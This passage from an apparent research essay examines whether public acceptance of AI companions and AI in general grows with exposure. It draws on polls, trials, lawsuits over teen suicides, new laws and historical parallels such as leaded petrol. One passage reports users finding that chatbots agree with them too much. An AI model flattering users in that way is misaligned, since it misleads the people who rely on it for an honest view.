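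Surveys that define AI companions loosely tend to produce the most alarming figures. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship, but the survey's definition was broad enough to include ChatGPT. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. Quinn's *Could AI Replace Human Friendship?* cites a YouGov survey in which only about 14% of British adults were familiar with the idea. The gap between the two British figures is too large for age alone to explain, and respondents probably had different products in mind.

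### Who approves, and of what?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* has the most direct questions about approval. Across 70 countries, 54% of respondents found AI companions acceptable for lonely people and 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable. Eleven percent would personally consider a romance with an AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* found that people were much stricter about children than about lonely older people. About 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73% wanted adults to actively discourage attachment. For lonely older people, only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits. So there does not seem to be a single norm about companions that could strengthen or weaken. Many people treat a companion as something like a remedy for a lack of human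 company, and worry when it is used by children who are still learning how to find that company.

The project also found that parents were more likely than other adults to use companions themselves (54.5% against 42.2%) and held less strict views about children's use. This could be because using companions softens judgment, because people who already approve of companions are the ones who use them, or because parents know more about what children do with AI.

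Each round of the project surveyed only about 1,000 people, or roughly 15 per country. The global averages are reasonable estimates, but regional differences based on so few people may be mostly noise. The respondents also seem unusually keen on AI: 67% used it for emotional support at least monthly, whereas only 10% of American adults told Pew they ever did so. Differences in country and question wording may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason to suspect that the approval figures are too high.

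In a larger survey for a Tokyo media company, YouGov questioned 9,912 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reported that 48% of those aged 18 to 24 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade, compared with about a quarter of people aged 55 and over. The category ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. These forecasts about happiness don't measure approval, since someone can expect a product to comfort people while thinking it wrong or sad that they need it. When asked about connection and sexual wellbeing, 50% of Indonesians expected an improvement, compared with only 20% of Americans and 9% of Britons.

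#### More use and more condemnation

Younger people use AI companions more, but they are not the most lenient about infidelity. In a July 2026 Talker Research survey of 2,000 American adults, 36% of Generation Z said flirting with an AI counts as cheating on a partner, compared with 24% of all respondents. Generation Z was also the most likely to have had a flirtatious or romantic conversation with a chatbot, at 27% compared with 11% of all adults. These results don't fit a simple version of the drift hypothesis, which predicts that the group that uses companions most will be the most lenient.

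The two groups need not overlap, since 27% and 36% add up to only 63%. Generation Z may be divided, with some members flirting with chatbots and others finding out about it.

Young people's harsher judgment could also be a sign that they take AI relationships more seriously, since anyone who considers it cheating to flirt with an AI must see the flirtation as something like a relationship. The judgment would then show a norm forming around the practice as people become familiar with it. This is speculation, because the poll did not ask for reasons, but people who condemn AI flirtation may not always be rejecting AI companions.

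Worry follows the same pattern as condemnation. In Australia, YouGov found that 64% of adults were uneasy about overreliance on AI relationships, rising to 72% among Generation Z and 76% among people who said they were often lonely. Exposure has not made these groups complacent, though they might have been even more worried without it.

### Has approval grown?

The closest thing to a repeated question is about behaviour. In September 2025, YouGov asked Australians whether they would sometimes rather stay home and talk to a chatbot than go out with friends, and it reported a similar preference in May 2026. Agreement went from 26% to 23% among Generation Z and from 24% to 22% among millennials. Each survey had about a thousand people, with far fewer in each generation, so changes this small could easily be chance.

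YouGov wrote in 2026 that Australians were "increasingly" turning to chatbots in personal ways, but its published figures don't establish that. In September, 28% said they had been emotionally vulnerable with a chatbot. Eight months later, in May, 15% said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one. A real drop that large in eight months is hardly believable, and because the wording of the question changed, the figures can't show a rise either.

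Common Sense Media calls its 2026 survey the first in a series, which may provide better evidence. But it plans to survey new groups of children each time, so the series alone won't be enough to tell whether any change comes from drift in the same people's views or from a new generation with different views.

Approval of AI romance started low and has little room to fall. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 88% of Americans surveyed in May 2026 were "not likely at all" to consider an AI partner.

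### How acceptance could spread

Companion use is mostly private, which makes it hard for people to know what is normal. In the Elon University survey, 39% of companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may believe that almost nobody else does, and keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Their friends may be doing the same. People's beliefs about how common companion use is then lag behind actual use, and disapproval seems more widespread than it is.

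This situation can change abruptly when people learn how common the practice is. If they also assume that common things are acceptable, a headline that 72% of teenagers have AI companions might do more to normalise companions than the companions themselves do. Verasight's headline that "almost no one" has bonded with a chatbot could have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have tested whether such headlines change attitudes to companions, but pollsters who use very broad definitions could help create the norm they are trying to measure.

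Acceptance could also spread without anyone deciding to adopt a companion. Among the companion users in the Elon University survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built around conversations with invented characters. A person might start by asking an assistant to improve an email to a difficult boss, then ask what the boss meant, and some weeks later just describe a bad day at work. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) links dependence to routine interactions like these. A person who starts this way never has to consider what other people would think, as someone downloading an "AI girlfriend" does, at least briefly.

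Many of these users would not say they had a companion. One told the Elon University researchers that AI was a place to vent suicidal feelings without judgment, and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." Such a person might not think a public debate about the ethics of AI companions applied to them.

Users who become attached to a chatbot have a reason to defend the relationship. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that chatbots are available at any hour, at little or no cost, and that users need not worry about annoying them. According to attachment theory, people become attached to partners who seem safe and reliable, and a chatbot can seem to be both. In the Elon University survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and another 40% said they would miss it a bit. Some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025.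 People who would feel such a loss may be reluctant to believe evidence that the relationship is bad for them, or they may know something about its value that outsiders don't.

Still, attached users do notice problems. In the Elon University survey, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. A majority expected AI to increase isolation and loneliness in society. One in five had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy, though a chatbot that tends to agree with people may not judge this well.

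### Do companions help or harm?

Growing acceptance would be reasonable if AI companions did little harm. The evidence so far suggests that they provide short-term comfort but no clear lasting benefit, and that they may harm people who use them heavily.

Users mostly speak well of AI companions. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% felt worse. But people who felt worse may have stopped using companions, in which case the survey would have missed them. Pew Research Center surveyed people who used chatbots for any purpose, and 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, while 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt.

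*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Part of the benefit came from feeling "heard." This helps explain the appeal of companions, but people who feel less lonely after a conversation may still be lonely in the long run.

A longer randomized trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found no such improvement. They assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

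The result is evidence against both the strongest hopes and the strongest fears. But with 183 people split between two groups, the trial could have missed a small effect. People assigned a chatbot for three weeks may also react differently from people who choose one and use it for years. An average of zero can also hide differences between users. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people.

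In 2025, Fang and colleagues ran a larger trial that followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT by text or voice. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation.

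#### Which comes first?

Loneliness is correlated with AI use in nearly every survey. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend. Its researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both.

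Studies that question the same people repeatedly can at least establish the order of events. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for a year to test whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. They also tracked major life events, such as divorce, that can make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that chatbots did not make people less lonely. An observational study can't prove the headline's stronger claim, that chatbots "will just make you lonelier", because it can't track everything that changes in people's lives.

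*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced interaction with people. If this explanation is right, each evening with a companion may be pleasant while the user's neglected friendships gradually weaken. The harm would be cumulative and hard for a satisfied user to notice.

Dependence can also be painful to the user. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) got used to particular kinds of attention from their companions and were upset when the chatbots' behaviour changed. Some relied on a chatbot for advice after it had supported them repeatedly. One was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". That participant used a companion but minded having to, which is closer to resignation than to acceptance.

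### Deaths, lawsuits and new laws

The harms that led to legislation were sudden and terrible. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

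California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's access, saying it could lead to a total ban for minors.

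Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and make them verify users' ages. The Federal Trade Commission had already ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companions on children. Italy's data protection authority restricted the companion app Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters that November.

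As with sexual deepfakes, the rules for AI companions became stricter as use spread. They match public opinion fairly well, since people worry most about children, but they do much less for an adult who slowly withdraws from friends. Hartzog and colleagues' distinction between "chops" and "nicks" in surveillance law also applies here, because lawmakers responded to deaths (chops) and left gradual dependence (nicks) mostly alone.

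A rule's effect also depends on which chatbots it covers. eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, separates companions from assistants mainly by how companies market them. A rule based on that definition could miss most of the people who confide in ChatGPT. California's law instead covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so it can include a general assistant even if its maker never calls it a companion.

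## Does public opinion grow easier about AI as use spreads?

Americans' concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed high since, even as they have used it more. By one measure it eased for a while, then rose again in 2026. In surveys across many countries, people see more benefit in AI than they used to but are also more nervous about it.

If exposure alone makes people accept AI, concern should fall as use and familiarity rise. This prediction is easier to test than the claims about deepfakes or companions, because pollsters have asked the public the same general questions about AI for several years.

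### The same question, year after year

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were mainly concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently, so that year's figure is not exactly comparable with later ones.

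Meanwhile, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though the wording of the question also changed. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

Another series looked much more like drift until 2026. Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. That fall alone would have been decent evidence that people were getting used to AI, but the figure rose back to 39% in 2026. By then, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in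 2024.

Pew's figures show almost no dip in concern between 2023 and 2025. People may have become less sure that AI does harm on balance but stayed uneasy about its spread. Most of the easing disappeared within a year.

Other recent polls show a similar mood, but each was taken only once, so they can't show a trend. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in September 2026, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% and 2% in February, but they also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

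As with the deepfake surveys, a difference in wording can look like a change of opinion. Among the polls Roser collected, Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Two months later, Gallup put the figure at 39%. Opinion probably didn't improve that much so quickly. Gallup's question offers a middle answer, which 52% of respondents chose.

### Young adults and their elders

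The averages hide large movements in opposite directions.

| Year | All adults: use ChatGPT (Pew) | Ages 18–29: mainly concerned (Pew) | Ages 18–29: more harm than good (Gallup) | Ages 50–64: mainly concerned (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 42% | 30% | 59% |
| 2024 | 23% | 39% | 27% | 56% |
| 2025 | 34% | 47% | 36% | 52% |
| 2026 | 44% | 55% | 47% | 47% |

The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Many young adults must have become more worried themselves, because the rise is too large to come only from new people entering the age group. Roughly a quarter of the group turned 30 during that period and were replaced by younger people. If nobody else had changed their mind, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned to produce the increase.

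Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell steadily, as the drift hypothesis predicts. Most of the shift was towards feeling equally concerned and excited, and the share who were mainly excited rose only from 7% to 8%.

If using AI made people less worried about it, young adults should have relaxed first. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Young adults may have had new reasons to worry, quite possibly about jobs. Gallup found that the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

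Exposure might soften people's judgment a little, as it does in the experiments with repeated headlines, while bad news about AI hardens it by more. Concern could then rise in the polls even if exposure had some effect, so a rise shows only that exposure was not the dominant influence.

### Benefit and nervousness together

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents results from the polling company Ipsos, which has surveyed opinion about AI across many countries since 2022. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said AI products made them nervous also rose, from 50% to 52%, after standing at 39% in 2022. The set of countries changed over the years, so small differences may not mean much.

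Since 59% and 52% add up to more than 100%, at least 11% of respondents in 2025 must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because a person can learn from experience that a chatbot saves time and still be nervous about where the technology is going. In India, an extreme case, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year and excitement by 2.

A newer Gallup study with Microsoft gives more support to the idea that use calms people. It found that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried less (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault it was not known whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or comfortable people are more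 willing to use it.

Frequent users tend to be less worried about AI than other people, but countries with many frequent users aren't necessarily less worried. Many wealthy Western countries have a large number of daily users and still rank near the top for worry. The United States was one of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed, along with Egypt and Palestine.

### Can people worry about AI and still get used to it?

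The American polls count against a simple version of the drift hypothesis, in which people worry less about AI the more they encounter it. They don't rule out a narrower version, in which particular uses become routine while general worry stays high or grows.

A survey question about AI in general leaves each person to interpret "AI" in their own way. Someone might have thought of homework cheating in 2023 and of losing their job in 2026. They could have given the same worried answer both times, even if they had stopped caring about the cheating.

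Pew asks about *increased* use of AI, which makes this harder to detect. Someone who has got used to all the AI that existed in 2023, and now objects only to having any more, would be "more concerned than excited" in both 2023 and 2026, even though their baseline had moved.

To find the narrower kind of drift, researchers have to ask about particular uses of AI. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans, who each considered 12 uses drawn at random from one half of a list of 100. They said how much experience they had of each use and rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7.

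People tended to rate the uses they had most experience with as the most acceptable, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). They had a lot of experience with AI that drafts emails and little with romantic robots, which scored 1.89 for acceptability. But this compares applications with each other rather than tracking opinions over time. People may draft emails with AI because they never saw anything wrong with it, and the correlation would look the same if nobody's opinion of any application had ever changed.

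Eriksson and colleagues also compared people with each other. Those with more experience of AI in general were more accepting, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. For uses by organisations, such as automated customer service, people with direct experience of a use were also somewhat more accepting of it (a typical correlation of 0.21). This is slightly stronger evidence that experience increases acceptance, because customers often don't choose whether to deal with a bot.

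People with more experience of AI saw more benefit in the applications and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness. They may have learned something true about AI or merely become used to it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance and experience may reinforce each other, because acceptable uses spread and become more acceptable as they do. If they are right, drift is most likely for uses that people have only mild doubts about, since few people will try the ones they find repellent.

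#### What heavy users still mind

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI users and non-users in more detail. Its survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 defined heavy users as those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users as those who had not used it in that time.

| View | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
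| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Its impact on education will be negative | 49% | 31% |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66% | 55% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

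Because the groups are small, a gap of less than about ten points could be due to chance. Heavy users were clearly less pessimistic about AI's overall impact and its effect on education. But they expected as much damage to privacy and jobs as people who never used AI did, and most of them wanted more regulation.

The privacy result matters most here because Hartzog and colleagues expected small intrusions on privacy to wear people down. Heavy users still noticed the risk, but they could expect to lose privacy and no longer object, and the survey did not ask whether they objected.

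The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 people in February and March and again in the summer. Following the same people is necessary to tell drift from generational replacement. Their view of AI's overall impact hardly changed in four months. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% across the two full samples, and by about as much among the people who answered both times. But four months is very short, and respondents reported using AI less in the summer than in the spring, so these results can't show what happens as exposure grows.

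### If the surprise wears off

People might also stop demanding regulation just because AI no longer surprises them, even if they find it no more acceptable than before. Similarly, the people who stopped tweeting about unusual weather had not come to like it.

One small study offers some support for the idea that public opinion grows easier about AI as use spreads. In *Shaping Opinion* (Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), 120 pupils aged 14 to 17 watched three AI characters, shown as simple coloured shapes, argue about AI and disinformation for 25 minutes, then took part in a question-and-answer session. Pupils who were surprised that an AI could hold an "opinion" wanted stricter regulation than those who were not (d = 0.43, p = .031).

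Here, d is the gap between the two groups' average answers, measured in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a surprised pupil picked at random would want more regulation than an unsurprised one about 62% of the time. The p-value means a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if surprise made no difference.

The study is weak evidence that surprise causes the demand for regulation, and so that the demand should fade as talking machines become ordinary. The researchers did not control who was surprised, and the surprised pupils may have been warier of AI from the start. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate. The researchers measured each attitude with a single question, and the one on regulation asked whether pupils' opinion about the need for laws had changed. They also tested six hypotheses, and a strict correction for that would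 require a p-value below about .008.

Among the same pupils, those who summed up the debate with words like "useful" or "interesting" wanted more regulation (an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale) than those who chose words like "weird" or "boring" (2.88). Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues take this to mean that competent AI alarms people more than clumsy AI. If so, demand for regulation could grow as the systems improve, even among people who are used to them.

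AI also still surprises many people. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes a YouGov poll in which 51% of Americans said AI was evolving faster than they had expected. People who got used to last year's chatbot can still be startled by this year's. As in the model of a moving baseline, surprise depends on whether AI changes faster than people adjust.

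### Using what one distrusts

Many people now use AI but disapprove of where it is going. "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical," Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew said in a statement accompanying the centre's report, according to The Next Web (2026).

People may keep using AI despite worrying about it because the benefits are personal and the harms are largely shared. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. A person who gives up ChatGPT loses its help with their work without changing the job market.

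Some of what looks like acceptance is closer to resignation, because people don't always have much choice about using AI. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

Companies can easily mistake growing use for approval. They see every visit and subscription, while people give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers rarely affect sales. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT use rose by ten points, while the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. A company that looked only at its own traffic would have seen growth and missed the decline in trust. This doesn't prove that companies ignore polls, but use gives them a stronger commercial reason to expand than public worry gives them to stop.

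Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). This brings them closer to the public's stated view, but it doesn't show that public opinion influenced them. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage, even though 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

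Elected politicians have more reason than companies to care about what people say about AI, but only if it affects how people vote. In the September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who trusted one party more were split almost evenly, so a worried voter had no obvious candidate. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres, by contrast, had become prominent in major midterm races. People who live near a data centre can oppose it without giving up their chatbots.

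## How can harmful drift be told from justified acceptance?

People who have got used to a harmful practice may give the same survey answers as people who have rightly stopped worrying about a safe one. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence beyond attitudes, above all evidence of whether the harm has fallen and whether the people who bear it agree. Four tests can provide some of that evidence, though none is conclusive alone.

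The main objection to the drift hypothesis is that fading alarm is usually a sign of learning. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, describes technology enthusiasts who argue that vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation all appalled people at first, and that today's shocks will become routine in the same way. If most fears about new technology prove exaggerated, then when opposition to an AI product fades, we should start by assuming that people have found it tolerable. But the enthusiasts list only technologies that most people now think turned out well, and omit harmful ones that people also got used to, such as leaded petrol.

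### Two technologies that became routine

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on it, partly because of doubts about safety, and critics warned that the babies might have severe abnormalities. Louise Brown was born healthy on 25 July 1978. Polls soon afterwards found that most Americans approved of IVF.

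One healthy baby was weak evidence that IVF was safe, so the first people to stop worrying were partly lucky to be right. Doctors then followed IVF children for years, compared them with other children, and found that most were healthy. They also found problems, especially premature births, because clinics often transferred several embryos at once and many women had twins or triplets. Clinics began transferring fewer embryos, and in Britain multiple births fell from about 28% of IVF births in the 1990s to 6% in 2019. IVF children still have a slightly higher rate of birth defects, perhaps partly because of their parents' infertility.

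This evidence counters the fear about the babies' health but not the objections of the Catholic Church, which still condemns IVF because it separates conception from sex and often involves discarding embryos.

Leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. In October 1924 the lead additive fatally poisoned five workers at a New Jersey refinery, and New York and several other places banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied 252 men. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might have different results and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for about four decades the industry paid for most of the research. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted in 1925 that the harm would grow so gradually that nearly everyone would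 be using the fuel before the public noticed.

A new baseline helped change scientists' minds about lead. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, argued that some lead in the body was natural, since even Mexican villagers living far from traffic had it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that scientists had confused typical levels with natural ones, and estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had begun to cut lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

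IVF and leaded petrol both alarmed people at first, but the public was reassured and came to see them as routine. Doctors kept checking the children born through IVF, while hardly anyone independent of the industry checked the effects of leaded petrol until the 1960s. Even leaded petrol is not a pure case of drift, since the public relaxed partly because an official committee had reassured them.

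### Wanting what one can get

Nobody wanted to be poisoned by lead, so it is easy to say that people were wrong to accept it. Acceptance is harder to judge when people have come to want what they have. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, an essay first published in the early 1980s, uses the fox to question the utilitarian idea that a just society gives people what they want. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes because it thinks they are sour, even though it thinks so only because it could not have them. Elster calls preferences that people form in this way adaptive preferences.

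Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, thinks this definition condemns too much. Children who stop wishing they could fly, and short adults who give up on basketball stardom, have also adjusted to what is possible, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum considers an adjustment deplorable when people stop wanting something they have a right to, such as health or safety. To call a preference adaptive in the bad sense, then, one needs to know how it formed and have a view about which goods people have a right to.

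Nussbaum cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A government that allocated medical care based on these complaints would have given priority to the widowers.

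### How technology changes morality

Repetition is only one way technology could change moral beliefs. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six others. Technology can add options, change how difficult or risky a choice is, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they perceive a situation. For example, contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and the taboo against it weakened. Some couples then had children outside marriage because their contraception failed or they hadn't used any, and this also lost some of its stigma as it became more common.

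Danaher and Sætra do not claim their list is complete. Still, a researcher who finds that people have become more tolerant of face filters should check whether filters have become cheaper, more useful or more expected before attributing the change to exposure. Danaher and Sætra also say that they are explaining what people believe is right, which may differ from what is right.

For Swierstra, moral rules mostly work as routines that people follow without thinking. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people argue about it openly, and a new routine may form. Technology can also reveal or hide a harm. Offering guests a cigarette was once good manners, but it became shocking after X-rays and computers helped show what smoking does. Central heating hides a harm when people do not connect their warm rooms with an oil spill. On this account, drift would be a change of routine without open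 argument.

Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, describe how that argument can fail to happen. They use "techno-social engineering creep" to mean the gradual spread of technologies that shape people's habits and preferences, through steps that each seem reasonable alone. One of the two writers learned that his son's school had picked the boy, a first grader, to wear an activity watch for nine days, even in bed and in the shower. Most parents were pleased. When he called the programme "child surveillance" in a letter to the school district, people suddenly saw why it was creepy. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, similarly argues that concepts such as "brain death" influence the moral effects of a technology. At the school, however, the phrase "child surveillance" had little lasting effect, and officials seemed to think that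 better disclosure and consent would solve the problem.

Frischmann and Selinger worry more that such programmes teach children to accept surveillance elsewhere. They make a similar claim about university students with fitness trackers, which they acknowledge needs empirical testing. The economist Richard Thaler dismisses such slippery-slope arguments and wants people to judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that such an argument can be sound if it includes a plausible mechanism that leads from one step to the next. For instance, they think satellite navigation in cars got people used to location tracking, which made it easier to sell apps that show where friends are. That is plausible, but they have no comparison with a society that got the apps first.

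### Is there a neutral place to judge from?

Technology also affects the values that people use to judge it. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined how people expressed new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. A sceptic could conclude that nobody can call a change "drift", because there is no standpoint outside all norms. On this view, critics who say that standards have slipped are only applying an older standard, which earlier technologies also shaped.

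If nobody can call a change drift, nobody can call it justified acceptance either, so this objection undermines the technology enthusiasts' argument as well as the critics'. In any case, people can judge a change by norms that did not change with it. Drivers in 1975 cared about their children's minds as much as drivers in 1923 had, and by that shared standard leaded petrol was a mistake.

In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. New information or experience can then justify a change in values, as it can other changes of belief. A change may be judged progress, regress, neutral or uncertain, and uncertainty is likely with new technologies because people lack relevant experience of them.

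Exposure is itself a kind of experience, though, so uneventful experience justifies acceptance only if any harm would have shown up in it. A driver who burned leaded petrol for ten years would have noticed nothing wrong whether or not the lead was harming children.

### Four tests

The most useful test is whether harm stays high when researchers measure it separately from attitudes, as they did with blood tests for lead. If complaints fall but the harm doesn't, people have stopped complaining for some reason other than a drop in harm. This doesn't prove they are wrong to accept it. Most people accept road deaths, for example, because they value cars. Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm, and a loss of privacy may not show up in any medical record.

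Researchers can also ask whether comparable people without exposure still object. If they do, exposure may have made everyone else more accepting, or the unexposed may know less, as some early critics of IVF did. Sometimes no suitable comparison group exists. The Mexican villagers Kehoe used for comparison seemed to be free of industrial lead, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Whether the people who bear the harm accept it also matters. If they object, acceptance by those who benefit from the practice is weak evidence that it is tolerable. But victims who stay silent may be resigned to the harm or, like Sen's widows, may have adapted to it.

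The last test is whether people still accept something after learning how they came to accept it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and uses people's own appraisal of a preference to identify the rational ones. Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and had apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme raised their awareness, they protested to the local authorities and would not have chosen to go back to living as before.

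Such explanations can persuade as well as inform. "Child surveillance" described the school's watches accurately, but the phrase was also loaded. And a belief with an embarrassing origin may still be true. A fair version of the test would also involve telling opponents of a practice that their alarm may come from its unfamiliarity, then seeing whether they still hold their view.

### Studies that could run the tests

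The simplest study would ask new samples of people about the same scenarios every few years. As the technology changes, though, the same words may suggest something different, so "a realistic AI video" may not mean in 2026 what it did in 2023. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing exactly what the video shows and whom it fools. They could also include an older offence, such as a photograph faked by hand. If people become equally lenient about both, AI is probably not the main reason.

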